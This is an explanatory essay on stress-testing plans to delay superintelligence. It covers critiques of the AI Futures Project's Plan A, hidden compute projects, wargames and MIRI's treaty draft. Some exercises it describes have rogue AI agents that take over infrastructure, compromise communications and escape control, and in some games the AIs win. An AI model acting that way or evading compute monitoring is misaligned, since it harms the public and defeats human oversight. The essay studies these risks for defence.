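The 48 percent is also much of the reason for their hurry. If the risk were the same every year, it would be a little over 6 percent a year, and an agreement that had to last 25 years would have about an 80 percent chance of failing. This matters for the choice between Plan A and Plan S, a much longer shutdown of AI development. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one author said Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports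 that the authors think the choice may depend on how optimistic someone is about the future of an agreement between the two countries.

That choice depends on what would happen if an agreement broke down, as well as on how long it has to last. One reader suggested destroying the chip factories and the machines needed to build new ones, so that the race would restart slowly if the agreement collapsed. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a small secret project would gain a much bigger advantage in a world with hardly any advanced chips.

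Secret projects are the other main way the agreement could fail. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate, made with 80 percent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, there is roughly a 10 percent chance of a larger diversion. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and that both governments are competent. It covers only how much computing power China could hide, and a hidden project would still have to build something dangerous before anyone found it.

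Another reader asked why a secret project would need more than ten years when the world had been only about a year from superintelligence at the time of the pause. One author answered that the project would have far fewer chips. In that version of the story, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 0.25 percent of the world's roughly 200 million. At the same efficiency, work that took a year with all the world's chips could take the project centuries. The published estimate is much shorter because the project could also use better methods discovered elsewhere. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much those methods improve, and the authors say their team had different intuitions about secret projects.

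The agreement has close to an even chance of breaking down, so what happens after a breakdown matters about as much as what happens if it holds. *Additional research for Plan A* describes a criticism from Tom Davidson, who warns that the plan piles up "dry tinder". During the agreement, countries build huge numbers of chips and promise not to use them for certain kinds of AI research. If the agreement collapsed, they could quickly switch those chips to the forbidden research, and the race might be faster than the one they had avoided. The main story doesn't show such a collapse, though the authors have a supplement on how the agreement might decline and would like someone to write a version that limits chips instead of research methods.

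### Objections to the plan

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half an agreement. The plan covers in detail how governments would see what every large data centre is doing, and how each side could destroy the other's computing power if the other cheated, but it includes almost no procedure for deciding what the data centres are allowed to do. One dispute in the story turns on whether most countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider a training method unsafe. Governments usually sign agreements to avoid settling disputes by bargaining power.

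The threat of destruction makes this gap more serious. Missile launches show up on radar, but a dangerous step in AI research might be visible only to experts who disagree about it. A country could also use the threat for other purposes, for instance if it depended less on AI than its rival and expected to gain from destroying both sides' chips. An author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better proposal, and considered even a loose arrangement much safer than a race. That may be true once the agreement exists, but the critic answered that the lack of structure makes governments less likely to sign it.

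Another reader exposed the same gap by continuing the story. In the continuation, India's leading company publishes a paper about making its AI smoother to use, and India's lenient regulator approves it. Academics start to suspect that the system has become more intelligent, though no standard test shows it. They write to the American regulator, which is also dealing with complaints about bias in a European system and about a floating data centre that harms fish. The reader despaired of regulators noticing such changes in time to stop them. Critics can expose gaps this way only because the original story was specific enough to continue.

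Friedman's main objection is that two countries can share a danger and still fail to agree on who gives up what. Plan A offers China access to advanced research and time to catch up, and he thinks these concessions would make the plan unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see an agreement that kept America well ahead as containment. Inspectors can show whether a country is keeping its promises, but they can't give it a reason to keep them as technology and leaders change.

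He also thinks the story gives both governments powers they don't have. In it, an American president quickly reorganises private companies and data centres, though Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate has to approve treaties. China becomes far more open to outside auditors than its government wants. The authors partly concede this, saying that American governance is among the subjects they are least sure about and lies further outside their expertise.

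A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement noticed an incentive that the scenario apparently overlooks. Presidential candidates in the story compete to offer ever more dramatic AI policies, and the simplest would be for the government to take over the AI companies, which the reader believes existing law allows. Yet the companies stay private. The equilibrium question should catch this kind of mistake, and finding one in such a careful scenario shows how hard it is to ask that question about every actor.

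Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise the scenario while it was being written, disputes the premise that the two countries will race. He expects AI to cause serious political disruption in both countries well before superintelligence. Republicans and Democrats would each fear what the other could do with it, and China's leaders, who care greatly about stability, would fear losing control of their population. Both governments might then become cautious for domestic reasons. He would rather see an international agreement grow out of domestic regulation, and he worries that treating a race as the default makes a race more likely.

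Ngo's argument is about this plan's premises, but it also applies to the method, because anyone who writes out a plan has to choose which actors to include. If the writer treats China and the United States as two actors competing for power, a race looks like equilibrium. If the actors are political parties, companies and security services, the writer may answer the same question differently. The writer can find out by rewriting the story with those actors.

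He also doubts that AI will become powerful as abruptly as the authors expect, because its effects on the world have so far been small compared with its test scores. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that speeding up AI research is itself a real effect, perhaps the most important one. Neither point settles how fast progress will be after 2029. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, which praises the plan, also wishes it said more about what happens if progress is slower.

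### Objections to the method

Ngo's other major criticism applies to any story that a planner uses as a recommendation. He calls *AI 2040* an "optimistic forecast" because it leaves out whatever its authors thought undesirable or implausible. Readers therefore can't tell why a particular event is included. In the story, people hand over power to AI systems in 2040, which the authors might consider ideal, the best realistic outcome, or an aim that others will readily accept. Ngo would want a much slower handover, and doubts that anyone really wants five centuries of scientific progress in five years.

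The authors separate the policies they recommend from the effects they predict, and the supplements explain many of their choices, but the distinction still gets lost. Alexander writes that superintelligence follows so soon after the handover "just for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems wanted until 2100 to be sure it was safe, people should give them that time. Yet most people will remember the year in the title. Ngo advised the authors to remove all dates after the agreement begins. The authors could also have labelled each major event as something they recommend, expect or merely tolerate.

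Friedman raises a harder problem, that a stress test can't simply "stipulate the political transformation" on which the plan depends. Semafor's *View* column similarly compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside greed and self-interest. Alexander openly makes America wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals still have to behave believably.

A planner who wants to know whether a policy would work has to assume that somebody adopts it, but should assume no more than that. For example, it is reasonable to stipulate that the president decides to propose an agreement. The planner should then use the incentives of the people involved to work out whether the Senate approves it, the companies obey it and the next president keeps it.

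Friedman's criticism applies to *AI 2040* here. The paper makes a careful case for why China would accept the terms, but it relaxes the same test for America, where he expects the terms to cause the most trouble. It therefore tests whether Plan A might work if Washington were determined to carry it out, but does much less to test whether Washington could become and remain that determined.

In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) proposes further work on the scenario, which he co-wrote. In a comment on the forum version of his post, he agreed that the plan "probably won't happen", because the American government would have to change course. He expects political will to grow as AI affects more people's lives, and still favours pitching the plan to the current administration and any later one. Alexander defends the plan on the grounds that governments in a crisis turn to whatever plan is ready. Both arguments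 support having a detailed plan available, but neither shows that this one is politically feasible in the United States.

Scenario scrutiny also puts its users at a disadvantage, because a detailed plan gives critics hundreds of targets, far more than a vague one. The authors suspect this is partly why the practice is so rare in AI policy, and they ask critics to compare Plan A with other real plans instead of with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. Larsen says nobody has publicly written out a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and he would like to see many competing stories.

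Friedman's own alternative would be a good candidate for writing out year by year. He prefers to start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, and to build from there. This sounds more realistic than a grand bargain, but the writer would have to ask what happens if AI companies are still on course to fully automate their research in 2030. Nobody has yet worked out whether those small steps could slow the companies down in time.

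## What do exercises with human players reveal?

Someone who writes a plan out year by year has to decide what every actor does, including the plan's opponents. In *AI 2040*, for instance, the same six writers decided what Washington, Beijing and the AI companies would do. In an exercise with human players, different people with different goals make those decisions.

### How an exercise works

In a *wargame*, people play opposing sides, and their decisions change what happens next. In a *tabletop exercise*, participants play the actors a plan depends on and talk through their decisions without moving real troops or patients. A *red team* attacks a plan as an enemy or a hostile critic would. It may play the enemy in a wargame or work alone, for example by trying to break into its own organisation's computers.

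An organiser could test the agreement between A and B on computing power by forming teams for the two governments, A's largest AI company and a third country. Each team gets the same public account of the situation, plus a private briefing. B's team might learn from its briefing that its engineers have just halved the computing power a dangerous system needs. A's players don't know this and have to judge B by its behaviour, as a real government would.

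In each turn, the teams write down their actions in secret, and an *adjudicator* works out their combined effect. If B moves chips to a hidden site, the adjudicator applies a rule, rolls a die or uses their judgement to decide whether A notices. The organiser can also add an *inject*, an event that no team caused. A's players might receive a satellite picture of a warehouse using far too much electricity and have 20 minutes to respond.

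Afterwards, in the *debrief*, the players reveal their briefings and explain their choices. A's team might admit that it spent the 20 minutes arguing about who has the authority to accuse B of cheating. The planners would then know that the agreement needs a rule for this.

Longer exercises give more detailed results, but fewer people can take part and organisers can rarely repeat them. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes a range of formats. In the shortest, a *decision game*, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a situation, and their answers usually don't affect what happens next. A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take over a year to plan.

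### What a live opponent adds

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opponent who is trying to win can think of some of those things.

Millennium Challenge, a huge American military exercise in the summer of 2002, was partly a test of new ideas about high-technology warfare. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He expected the Americans to intercept his electronic messages, so he sent orders by motorcycle. He attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 American warships in the simulation. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what his forces could do, and he stepped down in protest.

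The organisers refloated the ships because thousands of troops were waiting to practise other parts of the operation. But once they restricted the enemy, an American victory was no longer good evidence that the new ideas worked.

Players can also reveal consequences that planners haven't followed up. In one run of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise, missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which made Taiwan even more important because it produces most of the world's advanced chips. If the world's data centres held five years' worth of chip production, a month of new production would add less than 2 percent to the total. If missiles then destroyed four-fifths of those chips, the same month's production would add more than 8 percent to what remained. Plan A includes the threat of such attacks, so its planners need to know who would control the chip factories afterwards.

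### Exercises about advanced AI

Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and his colleagues developed one of the longest-running exercises, Intelligence Rising. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, four to 12 people usually play, and a game takes about four hours. In most games, two teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and two play technology companies.

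In each turn, a team chooses at most two policy actions without knowing what the other teams have chosen. The two-action limit makes players neglect some problems, as busy governments do. Each team also divides its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", a diagram of which AI advances depend on which others. The facilitator decides the results partly by comparing the teams' budgets and their scores for military, diplomatic and cyber power.

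Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. International agreements often emerged and then came under strain. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could dramatically change the course of AI development. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying very powerful AI. The planners of the agreement between A and B, who had prepared for the weaker state to cheat, should consider that it might attack instead.

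These findings come from structured interviews with the three people who ran most of the exercises, not from a count of how the games ended. The interviews can show that something happened repeatedly, but not whether it happened in 10 games or 30. Also, the game was mainly meant to teach players about the risks of AI, so its designers had reason to make those risks prominent.

The AI Futures Project has run its own four-hour exercise more than 30 times, with eight to 14 players. The players have included congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Play starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The AI Futures Project chose that moment because it is the last in the scenario that the group feels able to predict with any confidence.

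Most runs of the exercise end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks occur in every run, an invasion of Taiwan in some, and a world war in a few. These results are not independent support for *AI 2027*, because the exercise starts from that scenario's premises. The AI Futures Project says that about 25 exercises also informed the scenario.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises concern a single government's response to a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, with 50 participants in total. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the first of two turns, they learned that a cyberattack of unknown origin had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and utilities across the country and killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

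The players soon found that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to deter any move against Taiwan, but if an AI system was acting on its own, they would need China's help to lock down networks before the system spread. The players also said they would favour more aggressive action if they couldn't rule out further attacks. It would therefore be risky for a planner to assume that the government would wait for good evidence before acting.

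In the second turn, a week later in the story, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but thought the government had little ability to. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to disconnect first, and many of the machines might have come from foreign companies. They also wanted a private line to China for talking about rogue AI, which somebody would have to set up before the crisis.

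The players found some actions that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be infected. A government can prepare these without deciding which attack is most likely.

### How far the results can be trusted

Participants in only one of the four runs pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to coordinate their response. If each group has a one-in-four chance of noticing such a flaw, the chance that no group notices it is 75 percent with one run, 32 percent with four and 6 percent with ten. The one-in-four figure is very uncertain, but the calculation shows why a single run that finds no flaws is weak evidence that a plan is sound.

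RAND's exercises take two hours and need no preparation from participants, partly so that its researchers can repeat them with different people. Another report in the series, also called *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), covers ten exercises, with 119 participants, on the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having run hundreds of simulations.

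Software could make exercises much cheaper to repeat. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a system in which language models can play open-ended wargames or assist human players. A planner could use it to look for unexpected moves before inviting busy officials. But one model may miss the same possibilities in every run, and nobody knows how closely its choices match those a frightened minister would make.

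More runs can't correct a bias in the scenario. The Robot Insurgency players cared so much about identifying the attacker partly because the designers had hidden the attacker's identity. The designers also wrote the second turn in advance, and everyone played an American official, so nobody playing China or the AI could exploit a mistake the committee made in the first turn. The exercise was better suited to finding what a government lacked than to showing whether its chosen response would succeed.

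Two versions of the AI Futures Project's exercise show how much the starting assumptions matter. In one, which resembled Plan A, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI. It negotiated a pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China had the competent and worried government, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and fewer allies, and had nothing to offer an American government that refused to slow down. Kokotajlo thought that China's players could have pushed harder for an early deal. Each version was run only once, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the players. But the result supports Friedman's complaint that Plan A simply assumes the political change in Washington that it depends on.

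Rich Girven of RAND defends the exercises as a source of "structured feedback" in a field that is still largely speculative. Because this feedback comes from other people's judgement, an exercise can show that a failure is possible but not how likely it is. That may be enough for a stress test. If A's players find that nobody has the authority to accuse B, the planners can fix this without knowing how often it would matter.

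The players are usually not the people who would make the real decisions. Seventeen of the 50 participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises were current or former government officials, and the third run had one official and 11 analysts. Smith and colleagues wanted a wide range of participants because nobody has experience of such a crisis. That is a good reason when the aim is to find missing tools, because whether a government has a way to shut down infected robots doesn't depend on who is in charge. Analysts are much less reliable for predicting whether a president would order an attack.

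Organisers can try to recruit decision-makers as players. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for animal advocates and chose participants for their potential influence on the movement's direction. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a proposal for similar exercises for groups that work on AI safety. Its author hoped that simulations would build trust between leaders' teams and show how well the leaders work under pressure, but expected that getting leaders to attend would be hard. If they did not attend, the recommendations might have no effect.

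Smith and colleagues also suggest rerunning the scenario with the tools and response plans that players lacked the first time. If a team that can identify the attacker quickly still can't contain the AI, the government has evidence, before paying for the tool, that quick identification isn't enough.

### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016 the British government tested its plans for a flu pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. More than 950 people took part, including ministers, health officials, local emergency planners and prison staff. They started in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic, close to its peak. In this scenario, up to half the population could catch the virus, and 200,000 to 400,000 people could die.

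Public Health England, the agency that ran the exercise, concluded that the country's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Some organisations had planned without consulting each other, and nobody had an overview of the response. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, for example, but local officials doubted that the care system could support them. The agency identified 22 lessons, including some on emergency legislation, social care, handling large numbers of deaths and how the public would react.

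The government acted on some of the recommendations. In early 2017 Prime Minister Theresa May chaired a meeting that approved a programme of work, and a new board began to carry it out. Officials drafted an emergency powers bill that later became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. But preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away from the work, and the government had completed only eight of the 22 when Covid-19 arrived.

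Social care proved to be a weakness. In the month from 17 March 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes without testing all of them for the virus. Outsiders had been unable to press the government on the exercise's findings because the government didn't publish the report until October 2020, months after a newspaper printed a leaked copy.

The plan also had a deeper flaw that Cygnus was unlikely to reveal. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its first report (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, was for flu. The government thought that stopping a new flu virus from spreading would be impossible, so it planned mainly to cope with the illness and deaths. Hallett accepted that flu was a serious risk, but criticised the government for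 planning for only one type of pandemic and thinking too little about preventing the virus from spreading. The government practically abandoned the strategy when Covid-19 struck.

The designers of Cygnus also built the exercise on the assumption that nobody could stop the virus. By the seventh week, the imaginary virus was already everywhere, so the players had no chance to ask whether they could have contained it, even though the assumption was load-bearing in Dewar's terms.

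In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, officials held a smaller exercise called Alice about an outbreak of MERS, which, like COVID-19, is caused by a coronavirus. Participants asked for work on tracing the contacts of infected people and on the choice between quarantine and self-isolation. Both became central questions in 2020, but the national strategy was still the one for flu.

Nobody in 2016 could have known which virus would come next, but the designers could have varied how early infected people spread the virus, whether existing drugs worked and how many cases there were when the exercise began. Hallett recommended that governments assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case. She also wanted red teams from outside the civil service to challenge official plans and advice.

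To make findings harder to ignore, Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. The government would have to publish the findings within three months and a plan of action within six. These deadlines let Parliament and the press see what remains undone, though they can't force ministers to pay for anything. In autumn 2025 the government held Exercise Pegasus, its first national pandemic exercise since Cygnus. It used an imaginary virus other than flu and began when the virus first emerged, so the players had to decide whether to try to contain it.

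## How is missing operational detail found and filled in?

Players in an exercise usually discover that a step is missing when they try to take it. Players in a RAND exercise, for example, wanted to shut down infected robots but found they had no good way to do it. Planners can look for such gaps more systematically beforehand by asking the same questions about every step.

### Six questions about every step

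Operational detail is the information people need to carry out a plan. For each step, the planners should be able to answer six questions:

1. Who acts?
2. What gives them the authority?
3. What money, staff and tools do they have?
4. What has to happen first, and how long will it take?
5. How will anyone know whether the step has worked?
6. What happens if it fails?

Suppose the agreement between A and B requires A's inspectors to visit every declared data centre in B once a year. If B declares 200 data centres and each visit takes five people two weeks, A needs 2,000 person-weeks a year, or 50 inspectors who each spend 40 weeks on site. If A has only 12 people with the right training, they can visit 48 of the 200.

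Answering the other questions uncovers more gaps. B's data centres belong to private companies, so B needs a law that requires the owners to admit inspectors. Inspectors can't check a list of chips until B has compiled one. If they find 3,000 chips that aren't on the list, somebody has to decide whether this is a breach or a clerical error, and A has to know what it will do if B disagrees.

Planners can easily hide a gap by naming an organisation. If they write that "an international agency will verify compliance", they have answered only the first question.

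### How the American military reviews a plan

Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual *Joint Planning* (2020), reviewers check whether a plan is adequate, feasible, acceptable and complete, and whether it follows military doctrine. The first four criteria work just as well for civilian plans.

| Criterion | What the reviewer asks | How the agreement between A and B might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
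| Adequate | Would the plan achieve its goal if everyone carried it out? | Both states respect the limit, but better methods make systems below it dangerous |
| Feasible | Can people do it with the resources and time they have? | A needs 50 inspectors and has 12 |
| Acceptable | Is it lawful, politically supportable and worth the cost? | Inspectors would learn the trade secrets of the companies they visit |
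| Complete | Does it cover all the main tasks, the resources, the timing, and the signs that it has succeeded or should stop? | Nobody has decided when the limit ends |

Fixing one failure in a plan can cause another. A could make the plan feasible by recruiting the 38 missing inspectors from its own AI companies. But B would then have its competitors' engineers inside its data centres, and might no longer accept the inspections.

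Reviewers can check whether a plan is complete mostly by reading it, but they have to understand the problem to judge whether the plan is adequate, so it is tempting to concentrate on completeness. British officials could have answered all six questions about every step of their pandemic strategy and still have planned for the wrong disease.

The criteria also come from an organisation in which commanders can order people to do their part. Most long-term plans depend on companies, courts and foreign governments that the planners don't command.

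### Working back from the behaviour

In *Backward Mapping* (1979–80), the education researcher Richard Elmore described the usual approach to planning, which he called *forward mapping*. Planners start with what the leaders want and write increasingly specific instructions for each level below. Elmore objected that people at the top have much less influence over what happens at the bottom than this approach implies.

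In *backward mapping*, planners start at the bottom:

1. Describe the specific behaviour that creates the need for a policy.
2. Work out what the organisation closest to that behaviour would have to do, and what effect this should have.
3. At each level above, ask what people there can do to influence the behaviour and what resources they would need.
4. Write a policy that sends resources to the levels that can have the most effect.

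In Elmore's example of youth unemployment, planners who map forward might start with a law and a federal budget. Those who map backward start with a young person looking for work and an employer deciding whether to hire them, and then ask which organisations can affect that decision.

For the agreement between A and B, the behaviour might be an engineer at one of B's companies letting a training run continue past the limit. To prevent this, the engineer has to know how much computing power the run has used. They also need permission to halt a run that has already cost $200 million, perhaps in the middle of the night. Their company therefore needs a rule that protects them if they are wrong, and B's regulator needs up-to-date readings instead of a yearly declaration. Diplomats who began with the text of the agreement could easily have missed the engineer's need for permission to halt the run.

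Backward mapping works less well when the leaders are the problem. If B's government orders a secret training run, a rule that protects a cautious engineer won't help much. Elmore later recommended mapping both forward and backward. Planners can then look for gaps between the two maps, such as a regulator who is responsible for the limit under the treaty but never receives the engineer's readings.

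### Counting the agreements a plan needs

Even when every step has an owner, the steps may need too many people's consent. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied this in *Implementation* (1973). In 1966 the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, announced a programme of about $23 million to create some 3,000 jobs in Oakland, California, mainly for unemployed people from minority groups. It planned to fund public works such as an aircraft hangar and a marine terminal. Several years later it had spent only a small part of the money and created few of the jobs.

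Hardly anyone had opposed the programme's goals, but the participants had different priorities and deadlines and repeatedly needed each other's consent. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points that required 70 agreements.

If each of the 70 agreements independently has a 95 percent chance, the chance of getting them all is 0.95⁷⁰, or about 2.8 percent. At 99 percent each, it is about 49 percent. Planners can therefore improve a plan's chances by removing steps that need somebody's consent, even when that person would almost certainly give it.

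Many complicated programmes succeed, although this arithmetic implies that almost none should. Elinor Bowen explained why in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982). People who meet a refusal can try again, so an agreement rarely depends on a single attempt. Negotiators can also combine several agreements into a package, and early successes can persuade others to join. The table shows how much a second attempt helps if it has the same chance of success as the first.

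| Chance of each agreement at each attempt | Chance of all 70 with one attempt each | Chance of all 70 with up to two attempts each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 84% |
| 99% | 49% | 99% |

Grouping agreements into packages also helps. If negotiators settle the 70 agreements in ten packages, each with a 95 percent chance of success, they have about a 60 percent chance of settling them all.

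The 2.8 percent could be too low or too high because the agreements aren't independent. If a president's support decides all 70, the chance of getting them all could be 95 percent, the same as for one. If two officials want incompatible things, the chance of satisfying both is zero, however likely each is to agree on their own.

Second attempts also take time, and some refusals are final. If each of the 70 agreements has a 95 percent chance on the first attempt, the planners should expect three or four refusals in that round. If each takes three months to reverse and they must be handled one after another, the planners lose most of a year. If half of the refusals are permanent, perhaps because a law forbids the step, the chance of getting all 70 agreements with two attempts falls from 84 percent to about 16 percent, and further attempts hardly help. So a planner who has counted the agreements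 should next find out which people could refuse permanently, and either win their support early or change the plan so that it doesn't need them.

### Two plans to delay superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty to halt it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted.

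Much of the remaining detail comes from asking how the coalition could enforce that limit. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, so the coalition would track new chips from the factory and use intelligence agencies, power records and whistleblowers to find existing ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.

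But this limit, like the one between A and B, gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level falls by two-thirds every year. Inspectors would therefore have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and within a few years ordinary computers could be dangerous. A single discovery could speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth roughly two years of normal progress. So the coalition would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. It would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers, which is more practical than it sounds because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

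Because the proposal contains numbers, a reader can check whether its parts fit together. Sixteen H100 chips running at half their theoretical speed would take about four years to reach the banned level, so the limit on chips supports that ban well. But they would reach the level that needs approval in only about two weeks, so the coalition would need a way other than monitoring large data centres to catch unapproved runs of that size.

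Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for delaying superintelligence until 2040, allows controlled progress instead of a halt. The project has published supplements on verification, security, secret projects and the possible decline of the agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists who would have to do what with AI chips. The table compares some of the answers in the two proposals.

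| Question | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who acts? | A council that starts with the United States and China, and a technical body | Both governments, along with the factories, buyers and data centres that they register and inspect |
| What gives them the authority? | A treaty, for which MIRI has drafted the text | An agreement between the two governments, with American governance listed as needing more work |
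| What tools do they have? | Inspectors with constant physical access to chips, and later devices built into the chips | Software that lets either country stop the chips, and checks that are still in development |
| In what order? | Transparency measures first, building up to the full ban | An agreement in 2029, then a ceiling that rises until superintelligence in 2040 |
| How do they know it works? | They count chips, monitor their use and interview researchers | Data centres publish the size of training runs and prove what code they are running |
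| What if someone cheats? | Sanctions and visa bans, then action to disrupt the project | Either country can stop or destroy the other's computing power |

MIRI's team wanted the agreement to adapt quickly, so they wanted few governments to have a say in changing it. This is the remedy that Pressman and Wildavsky's count suggests. But both plans still need the consent of many others. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, cloud providers and equipment makers would all bargain over their part in Plan A. Some of them could refuse permanently, because they make things that nobody else can yet replace.

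Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the agreement's restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving AI safety problems and agree on which methods work, but they leave the exact conditions open. If either leading government could decide alone that the conditions had been met, it might do so when it expected to win the race that followed.

Like the AI Futures Project, MIRI's team has to assume a political change. It acknowledges that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and expects leaders to act once they understand the danger. Its staged version is more realistic, because governments can start by exchanging information and add restrictions as support grows. This is close to the gradual approach Friedman prefers. However, the team warns that delay makes a halt harder to enforce, because more chips spread around the world and methods improve.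 The early stages therefore need deadlines, or the later ones may come too late to work.

Larsen lists a good deal of unfinished work on Plan A and asks for research on secret projects, verification, the economics of very advanced AI and the structure of American regulation. He says the group may offer prizes for this research, which could change the plan substantially. For example, if secret projects are much easier to hide than the group thinks, an agreement with a ceiling that rises for a decade might be worse than a complete halt.

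Verification is the most urgent gap because both plans depend on it. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself judges that many essential systems don't exist yet. He reports that core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring either hasn't started or isn't on track. Plan A would need declarations and new equipment for about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, and he thinks the story allows roughly three years to get there from early prototypes. Even if this succeeded, the remaining 1 percent would equal about two million H100 chips at the time of the story's agreement.

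Friedman adds that the plan's use of outside evaluators would reduce how much government officials have to know, but wouldn't give anyone the legal authority to act on the findings or a procedure for settling disputes. The two countries would also still have to take some things on trust, such as the first declaration of how many chips exist.

Other researchers are more hopeful about the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special equipment in the data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides trusted to analyse secret data. By December 2026 the tools still weren't ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, notes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload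 verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. This gives planners a fallback, but a far more disruptive one, since it would also stop useful work that the treaty didn't need to forbid.

Engineers are now working out some of the missing detail. *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a two-day workshop in Berkeley where participants largely agreed on the simplest useful system. One side declares what its data centre is computing, and the other checks this with devices that sit outside the chips and can be added to existing buildings. Previously, the field had not agreed on the next steps or on "who does what".

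The technical design *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* partly addresses what happens if a step fails. Devices on the data centre's network would collect the evidence, and isolated computers would check it. The fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, if they become practical. These show mathematically that a claim is true without revealing the data behind it. The design also reduces how much either side has to trust the other's hardware.

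Planners can sometimes fill in missing operational detail by borrowing from existing rules. Astral Codex Ten compares Plan A's chip rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, where factories and pharmacies already register and accept inspections. Officials can copy the forms, databases and penalties that work for registration, but the comparison is less useful for enforcement because pharmacies don't have to admit inspectors from a rival country.

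### What the AI companies have published

Outsiders can follow a plan's progress only if it contains steps they can check. The American government's AI Action Plan has 103 recommendations, and the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) tracks the progress of each. By 27 August 2026, agencies had made publicly verifiable progress on a majority of them. That is good evidence that the government is carrying out its plan, though the plan could still be inadequate.

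The AI companies' plans for superintelligence offer much less to check. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence available by 3 June 2026. For existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a D+. Google DeepMind received a D, and the other six companies failed. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored better because of their research record and support for outside researchers.

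Many of the gaps concern authority. The reviewers couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. xAI has thresholds for dangerous abilities but no procedure for deciding about release when a model crosses one. An xAI employee who discovered that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have no agreed next step. Backward mapping is good at finding this kind of problem.

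The companies' answers vary. The leading companies put much of their effort into technical research, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One reviewer replied that "detection is not prevention". Z.ai, a Chinese company, largely defers to its government, which the reviewers called "complete passivity". The leaders of the French company Mistral tend to play down the danger.

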